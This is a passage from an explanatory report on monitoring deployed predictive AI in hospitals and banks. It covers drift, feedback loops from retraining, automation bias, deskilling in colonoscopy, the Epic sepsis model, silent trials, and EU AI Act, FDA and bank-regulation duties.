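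The untreated patients may also be unusual. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that a hospital can still detect a change by tracking how often untreated patients with a given score deteriorate. This works if staff choose whom to treat using only the score and other recorded information, or if the difference between untreated patients and the rest stays constant over time.

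Growing trust can break the second condition. Suppose nurses at first leave a mixed group of flagged patients untreated but, as their trust grows, leave only those who look clearly well untreated. A smaller share of untreated patients will then deteriorate at each score, which could cancel out a real rise in risk.

### When the records agree with the model

Some labels depend on human judgment. Suppose a doctor decides after each stay whether the patient deteriorated, and can see whether the model flagged them. In cases where the model was wrong, the doctor adopts its verdict 80% of the time. After the new strain arrives, the records look like this:

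| Per 1,000 patients | What happened | What the doctor recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, deteriorated | 80 | 136 |
| Flagged, did not deteriorate | 70 | 14 |
| Not flagged, deteriorated | 40 | 8 |
| Not flagged, did not deteriorate | 810 | 842 |
| Sensitivity | 66.7% | 94.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 53.3% | 90.7% |
| Error rate | 11% | 2.2% |

The model looks excellent because the label now partly records the model's own predictions. The new strain raised the true error rate from 9% to 11%, but the recorded rate rose only from 1.8% to 2.2%. A drift detector would have to pick up a change one-fifth as large as the real one.

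Deaths and transfers to intensive care are harder to misrecord, but a self-fulfilling prediction can still change whether they happen.

### Retraining on the model's own mistakes

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated what happens when a hospital repeatedly retrains such a model. They used the records of about 31,000 intensive care patients, roughly 10% of whom died. Each round of the simulation had three steps:

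1. The model predicted which patients would die. At the start, it wrongly predicted death for 20% of survivors.
2. If doctors trusted a wrong prediction of death, they were assumed to give the patient only palliative care. The patient then died, and the simulation changed the label from "survived" to "died".
3. The researchers updated the model with the altered labels and reset its cut-off to keep the false positive rate at 20% according to those labels.

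When doctors always trusted the model, its false positive rate on unaltered test data rose with each update. The AUC stayed stable because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order while the cut-off moved to include more survivors. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed this increase.

Updating a model is normally worthwhile. In the same data, a regularly updated model beat one trained only on records up to 1997 when predictions didn't affect the labels, but did worse than the old model when they did. False positives rose more slowly when doctors trusted the model only some of the time, and when the researchers kept the original data in the training set. Retraining on only the latest year of data was among the worst policies, although earlier research had recommended it for adapting to a change in a hospital's record system.

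*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) extended the simulations to income and credit data. When the initial error rate was high, complex neural networks deteriorated faster than simple models, because they could fit the false labels more closely. Automated methods for finding the false labels did no better than chance on the credit data. A silent trial can't reveal the problem either, because staff can't act on predictions they don't see.

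The 2022 simulations also suggest that human checking protects future models. When people kept a random half of the model's errors out of the records, later versions deteriorated less than when a stricter cut-off halved the number of errors. This may be because random checking preserves some correct labels for every kind of patient the model misjudges, while a stricter cut-off removes only the borderline errors.

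Both papers describe complete trust in the model as a worst case, but it is implausible in intensive care. Among 1,000 patients, 100 would have died anyway. If the model wrongly predicts death for 180 of the other 900 and they all die, the death rate rises from 10% to 28%, which any hospital would notice. The loop is more plausible when the label is a diagnosis or a written judgment, because a false label doesn't cause an extra death.

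Retraining can also teach a model the opposite error, because successful treatment makes correct alerts look like false alarms. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) describes how updating a score that already guides treatment makes it miscalibrated.

In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (2025), Colacci, Adam and colleagues estimated the size of this effect for CHARTwatch, which predicts patient deterioration on medical wards at a Toronto hospital. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts, then simulated retraining. Each retraining reduced the AUC by less than 2%, but the losses accumulated. The worst-case simulations assumed that clinicians trusted the model completely, but the surveyed clinicians disagreed with 34 of the 100 alerts.

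Retraining can still help hospitals despite these results. Feng and colleagues tested their monitoring method on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the method raised an alarm about the version that was not retrained, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated.

### Does using AI erode the skill to check it?

Staff can catch a model's errors only if they can still do the task themselves. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible polyps during colonoscopy. The software was on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.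 The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Colonoscopies | Share in which the endoscopist found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After its introduction, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After its introduction, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenomas are growths that can become cancerous. The rate of detecting them without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 31% lower than before.

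Detection with AI was no better than it had been before the centres introduced it, so the 2.9-point advantage for AI in the last two rows is a misleading measure of its benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of such software, because using it had already made doctors in the control group less vigilant.

The study was observational, and other changes could explain the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients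 from their waiting lists and may have changed the mix of patients.

Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest at the start, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy, arguably the more important measure, hardly changed.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The estimated change in the odds of finding one ranged from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. This range excludes a fall as large as the one in Poland,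 although the two studies counted different types of growth.

The Polish study also measured doctors who were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian study measured doctors who had stopped. Both results could be right if doctors who use AI get into the habit of waiting for its prompts and lose that habit once they stop using it. That would be a change in attention rather than a loss of skill, but patients seen on days without AI would be at risk either way.

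In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may redirect their effort to other parts of the examination when a tool reliably takes over one part. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the tool fails. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice without it. In their reply, the Polish researchers described their study as "hypothesis-generating".

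On the example ward, staff originally caught 70% of the patients the model missed. If that share fell by 21%, the relative decline in the Polish study, they would catch 55%. After the new strain, they would find 22 of the 40 missed patients instead of 28.

### Why a falling override rate is ambiguous

The override rate is the share of a system's recommendations that staff reject. Suppose the ward's rate falls from 30% to 10%. The manager may take this as proof that the model has improved, but nurses may simply be checking less:

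| | At first | Better model | Less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 150 | 100 | 150 |
| Wrong flags | 70 | 15 | 70 |
| Wrong flags overridden | 42 (60%) | 9 (60%) | 14 (20%) |
| Right flags overridden | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Override rate | 30% | 10% | 10% |

The better model produces fewer flags, but a quiet month would too. To tell the two apart, the hospital needs to know what nurses think before they see the model's output. Adam and colleagues' 2022 paper suggests recording clinicians' opinions immediately before and after they see a prediction, for a random sample of patients.

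If nurses initially disagree with 30% of the flags but override only 10%, they are giving up their own judgment in most disagreements. If they initially disagree with only 10%, the model has probably improved, unless the nurses have lost skill or their judgment has shifted toward the model's output. To rule that out, the hospital can have an independent reviewer judge the same patients without seeing the flags.

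Accuracy measures can mislead too. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems after deployment and found that calibration often worsened before any detectable change in how well the systems ranked patients (the AUC). A dashboard showing only the AUC would have given a late warning.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the software company Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model independently at a large academic hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and generated alerts in 18% of all hospital stays.

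These figures imply that most alerts would be false alarms. If 70 of 1,000 patients had sepsis, the model would flag 180 patients, of whom roughly 23 would have it. Staff who receive so many false alarms may start to ignore all alerts, which is known as alert fatigue. This is the opposite of over-reliance, and it makes the override rate even harder to interpret, because a high rate could mean that nurses are carefully rejecting bad alerts or that they have stopped reading them.

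Sepsis alerts surged in the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic. COVID-19 can cause fever and rapid breathing, which are also signs of sepsis, so the change in patients could have produced more alerts without any change in the model.

Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that Epic's sepsis model performed worse when they counted only predictions made before treatment began. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and drugs, and a model that uses the patient's record can pick up that suspicion from the orders. A score that rises afterwards may look accurate in a test but gives the doctor little new information. If doctors began to wait for an alert before ordering tests, the model would also lose some of the information it depended on. These results describe the original version of the model, which Epic has since revised.

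### The strike on a school in Minab

In February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed about 120 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. US forces were using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026.

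The deaths are established, but it is unclear what role AI played. Outdated intelligence could also mislead a planner using paper maps, so it doesn't by itself implicate the software. To show over-reliance, investigators would need to establish what the system recommended, what contrary evidence its users had, and whether they had time to check it. If the officials' account is right, old information and too little checking combined to cause the strike, and a more accurate algorithm or a human sign-off might not have prevented it.

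## How do organisations monitor deployed systems, and what do the rules require?

Monitoring has to begin before staff see any scores, because many of the checks that distinguish the three failures depend on records from before launch. A hospital can't tell whether nurses have started to neglect unflagged patients unless it knows how often they used to check such patients. It also can't recognise drift without knowing how well the model first worked on the hospital's patients.

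### Testing a model in silence

In a silent trial, a model runs on live cases but staff don't see its output. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes a silent trial of 12 models at Stanford Health Care. Each model predicted whether a blood test would give an abnormal result, so that doctors could eventually skip tests with predictable results. The researchers had trained and tested the models on stored records from 2015 to 2021. For five weeks in early 2023, the models made a prediction whenever a clinician signed an order for one of the tests, and software later paired the prediction with the result.

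All 12 models had a lower AUC on live cases than on stored records. The falls ranged from 1 to 8 percentage points and averaged 4.7. Four of the models show the range:

| Result predicted | AUC on stored records | AUC on live cases |
|---|---|---|
| Calcium | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Haemoglobin | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| White blood cells | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Sodium | 0.79 | 0.71 |

The fall for calcium could easily be chance, but most of the others are too large for that. Corbin and colleagues suggest three causes. The data may have drifted since 2021, some information in the research database may not have been available when the order was placed, and the live system's data may not have matched the research data exactly. The trial couldn't separate these causes. Only the first is drift, and the other two would have lowered accuracy from the first day, even with recent training data.

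Cloud computing for the whole trial cost less than $300. The larger expense is staff, since a hospital needs people who can connect the data, evaluate the models, work with the record system and keep the network secure.

A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to a model or whether patients will benefit. Its accuracy figures may also not be comparable with those collected after launch. If doctors start skipping the tests whose results Stanford's models predict most easily, the hospital will no longer have results for those tests, and the models will look less accurate because only the harder cases remain.

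The example ward sees about 100 deteriorating patients in a month. If the model flags 76 of them in a silent trial, its true sensitivity is probably between 67% and 83%. The hospital should decide before the trial what result would be good enough, because a team that has spent a year on a model will be tempted to accept any result. During the same month, the hospital can also record how many of these patients staff catch unaided.

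### From the first ward to withdrawal

If the model passes, the hospital can switch it on in one ward and add others in stages, preferably in random order so that the waiting wards provide a fair comparison. One named person should be responsible for the model and have the authority to turn it off, even at night, without calling a meeting. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams often offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. Better evidence would include a named reviewer, the trigger for intervening, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

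The owner also needs someone to challenge the model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written for US banks, uses "effective challenge" to mean criticism by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get a model changed.

A monitoring plan for the ward might look like this:

| What staff review | How often | What triggers action | First response |
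|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs: missing or frozen readings | Daily | Readings missing for 5% of patients | Hide the scores and repair the feed |
| Outputs: number of flags | Weekly | Fewer than 21 or more than 54 | Look for a change in patients or software |
| Human decisions: routine checks on unflagged patients | Monthly | Under 95% done on time | Review workload and retrain staff |
| Outcomes: unflagged patients who deteriorate | Monthly | 34 or more | Review a random sample of records |
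| Outcomes: wards with and without the model | Every six months | No sign of benefit | Decide whether to keep the model |

The limits on flags allow for chance variation. With 250 patients a week, the model will flag 37 or 38 on average, and if nothing on the ward changed, the weekly count would fall outside the limits only about once in several years.

The fourth row counts unflagged patients who deteriorate because treating flagged patients doesn't affect that number. About 20 of the 850 unflagged patients normally deteriorate each month. The new strain would raise this to 40, which would probably trigger a review as soon as the first month's outcomes were known. Neglecting unflagged patients could also raise the count, so the owner would need the third row to tell the two problems apart.

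Staff also need a quick way to report individual incidents. A useful report records the score, the model version, what the nurse saw and what other evidence was available at the time. Without those details, an investigator can't distinguish a model error from over-reliance on the model.

Some incidents will justify switching the model off. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) lists a sepsis model that was temporarily out of use during the COVID-19 pandemic, when alerts had risen by 43%. A ward that has relied on a model's alerts for two years can't safely return to its old routine immediately, so the plan should specify who will do the extra rounds. Occasional practice without the model would show whether staff can still work safely without it.

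### When the hospital can't inspect the model

The hospital can also run a silent trial of the hosted language model that writes handover notes. The model could generate notes for a month without the ward using them, and nurses could compare a sample with the notes their colleagues wrote. But the provider can change the model as soon as the trial ends, so the results may not apply to the version the hospital later uses.

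Because the hospital did not build the system, its contract should cover pinned versions, notice of changes, access to logs and a contact for incidents. The hospital still needs its own regression tests and regular audits of a random sample of notes.

If an update fails its tests, Chishti and colleagues propose changing the prompt, revising the workflow or switching to a fallback, then testing again. For the ward, the fallback could be another model or handwritten notes. A team with its own predictor can rerun a saved copy on old data to find out whether the model or the patients changed. A hospital using a hosted model may know that the notes have got worse but not why. Its rule for withdrawal should therefore depend on the quality of the notes and not require proof of the cause.

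Privacy makes a joint investigation harder. The provider may not be allowed to see the patients' records, and the hospital has those records but can't see inside the model.

### What organisations do in practice

In the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated it for bias. Many hospitals therefore relied on tests done elsewhere. Stanford's experience shows that even testing a model on a hospital's own stored records can overstate its performance. Some evaluations may have been single tests before launch, so the share of hospitals that monitor their models continuously could be much lower.

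Amusa and colleagues reviewed published accounts of clinical models in use and found that few described ongoing monitoring. Hospitals may monitor models without publishing papers about it. But most of the accounts came from large academic hospitals in rich countries, which probably have more staff for this work than other hospitals.

In one case from the review, two Duke University hospitals introduced automatic alerts based on an early warning score. Nurses ignored 86% of the more than 175,000 alerts, and the researchers found no effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care. A monthly count of ignored alerts would have revealed the problem long before the outcome study was finished.

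A sepsis model at the University of California, San Diego, gave each nurse fewer than two alerts a month. The hospital measured an outcome that matters to patients: the death rate among those with sepsis, which fell by 1.9 percentage points after the model was introduced. However, the study compared 705 days before launch with 145 days after it, so other changes in care could explain some or all of the fall.

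Other health systems often measure benefits that are easier to track than patients' health. LSE's *Health systems are pouring billions into AI* (2026) summarises a white paper by the World Economic Forum and LSE Health, which argues that the best-demonstrated benefits are those closest to the technology, such as time saved on paperwork. Effects on patients' health remain largely unmeasured. The paper attributes this partly to purchasing decisions by people who don't bear the consequences of mistakes.

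The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has collected practitioners' accounts of why monitoring fails. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The comments were anonymous and the participants weren't a random sample, so the comments identify possible problems but not how common they are.

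Participants complained that they lacked reliable correct answers to compare outputs with, and that some effects appear only after long follow-up. User feedback is a poor substitute because most people ignore pop-up surveys, and those who answer may be mainly the unhappy ones.

Organisations also struggled to hire experts or train existing staff, and some avoided monitoring because of its cost. One participant described waiting months for approval to begin a field study, by which time a hosted model may have changed.

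Getting the information needed for monitoring can be hard, even within an organisation. Some employees use AI through personal accounts, so their employer doesn't know which systems to monitor. Outside the organisation, providers treat much of the relevant information as proprietary and have little incentive to report incidents.

Human factors made up a larger share of the comments at the workshops than of the excerpts from the literature. Rao and colleagues take this as a possible sign that researchers have neglected these factors. That would fit the experience at Duke, where the technical system delivered its alerts but there were difficulties with how nurses used them.

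### Which rules apply, and when?

Most duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, and the Act divides these duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system. A hospital that buys the ward's model is a deployer. A hospital that builds its own can be both, which means more legal duties along with more control over the model.

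In the amended EU AI Act, published by the European Commission, Article 14 covers human oversight, Article 26 covers deployers and Article 72 covers monitoring by providers after a system is on the market. Amendments adopted in July 2026 postponed many of the duties. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm A&O Shearman, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. The ward's model would probably count as a medical device and fall under the later date.

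The postponement applies to the chapter containing Articles 14 and 26, but Article 72 is in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists the duties to monitor and report serious incidents as applying to providers of many such products since 2 August 2026. If that reading is right, the ward's vendor must already collect evidence of compliance with requirements that won't apply to it until 2028.

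US banks have guidance but no equivalent set of duties. In April 2026, three regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The new version is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It excludes generative AI and AI agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from one of the three regulators, explains that these technologies are new and changing quickly, and announces a planned request for information about banks' use of them. The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) reports that regulators have been questioning banks about AI but have not yet told them what they should do.

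NIST sets no binding rules for hospitals or banks. Its 2026 report lists the difficulties of monitoring and leaves others to choose the methods and thresholds.

### Awareness of automation bias

The AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Under Article 14, providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers to stay aware that they may tend to over-rely on the system. Overseers must also be able to interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system.

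Awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy, since trained physicians and people warned in advance still followed bad advice. A vendor could plausibly meet the AI Act's awareness requirement with a paragraph in the manual. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the requirement is hard to enforce and that, by focusing on providers, the Act neglects design and context as causes of the bias.

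The Act also has stronger requirements. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, and Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator could reasonably argue that a nurse with four minutes for each case lacks the necessary support. But neither article requires anyone to measure how many wrong outputs the overseers catch, so a hospital could comply on paper even if its overseers caught only 30% of them.

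When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. This is a stronger safeguard than awareness, but EU or national lawmakers can waive it for police and border control where they consider it disproportionate.

The ward's vendor might not have to comply with part of Article 14. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes a new power for the Commission to limit certain duties, including this one, where product law gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify the cases in which this applies.

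### Rules about drift and updates

The rules deal with drift more directly. Under Article 72, providers must systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Deployers must monitor the system's operation, tell the provider about risks and suspend use if necessary. If they control the input data, they must also ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative.

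These duties depend heavily on the vendor, because a deployer monitors "on the basis of" the vendor's "instructions for use". If the ward's instructions cover only missing readings, the hospital could follow them and never look for the new strain. The Commission's template for providers' monitoring plans isn't due until 2 September 2027, three months before the first postponed duties begin.

The required period for keeping logs could also be too short for outcomes that take a long time to appear. Deployers must keep automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A lender that kept its logs for only six months would delete them before many of its borrowers had time to default.

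Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to reduce the risk of biased outputs feeding back into a system that continues to learn after its release. This may not cover a fixed model that a hospital retrains once a year on records the model has already influenced.

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many medical AI systems as devices. A manufacturer normally needs fresh authorisation for a significant change, which discourages retraining. Under a 2022 law, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they carry. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, which makes it easier to respond to drift it expected. The plans are optional, though, and a plan to retrain on data from new patients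 won't help if the problem is a change in a hospital's workflow. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift, but the request created no new duty.

The bank guidance recommends continuous monitoring for changes in customers, products and markets. This includes monitoring models from outside vendors, even when the vendor keeps the code secret. The guidance doesn't cover hosted language models, though a bank could sensibly monitor them the same way. The AI Act's duties may not apply to the tool that drafts the ward's handover notes either, since a tool that only drafts notes might not count as high-risk. The systems that change most often without their users' knowledge therefore have some of the weakest monitoring rules.

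### Does any rule require evidence on outcomes?

The AI Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. The provider states that purpose, so it can influence what counts as success. For example, accurate predictions are enough if the ward's vendor describes its product as a tool for predicting deterioration, but if the vendor promises fewer deteriorations, the evidence should include what happens to patients.

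Article 26 of the Act also requires deployers to report serious incidents immediately. These include deaths and serious harm to health that a system causes directly or indirectly. But incident reports will not reveal an accurate model that helps nobody, because it causes no incidents. Omission errors are also easy to miss, because a patient whom nobody flagged looks like any other patient who became ill.

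The bank guidance recommends "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's outputs with what happened. For a credit model, that means checking whether predicted defaults match actual ones. This tests the model's accuracy but wouldn't show whether using it led to better loans. The guidance also recognises that an accurate model can be risky if a bank misuses it, a risk that many technical tests don't cover.

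None of these rules requires an organisation to compare outcomes with and without the system. They address concept drift most directly, automation bias more in principle than in practice, and output-outcome misalignment mostly when it causes an identifiable harm.

### Are the duties too weak or too costly?

Critics who find the duties too weak can object to the delays as well as the content. Until the postponed articles take effect, the AI Act doesn't require a hospital to appoint a competent person to oversee a model used on a ward, although medical device law and professional duties still apply. In banking, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the new guidance for leaving bankers to resolve many concerns about AI agents on their own.

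The opposing case is that monitoring uses money and expertise that organisations could spend on care or service. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) acknowledges that late technical standards and slow national preparations made compliance more burdensome than expected. Partly because of the burden on smaller firms, it also softened the general duty to ensure that staff understand AI, so providers and deployers must now take measures to support that understanding. Another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, defends the exclusion of generative AI from the bank guidance because the technology changes too fast for a fixed framework. It adds that the new guidance recognises the risk of not using models.

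Where people have few alternatives, a standard of evidence that suits a well-staffed European hospital could leave many patients with no care. LSE gives the example of Indonesia, which has about 1,000 psychiatrists for roughly 300 million people.

Monitoring also costs small hospitals more relative to their size. Suppose monitoring the ward's model takes £40,000 of staff time a year, and the model prevents 40 deteriorations per 1,000 patients. A hospital with 12,000 patients a year pays about £83 for each deterioration prevented, while one with 600 patients pays about £1,670. Even the higher figure is well below the £10,000 assumed cost of a missed deterioration, but the small hospital may not have £40,000 or anyone who can do the monitoring.

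The critics are most convincing about what organisations have to measure, and the defenders about how much they have to document. A regulator could address both by requiring fewer documents and a few more measurements, such as the share of planted errors that staff catch and the share of unflagged patients who deteriorate. Small hospitals could pool their data or have the vendor run the tests, with an outside body checking the results. Measuring outcomes would still be expensive, so it makes sense to require it first for systems where a wrong decision can kill someone or send them to prison.
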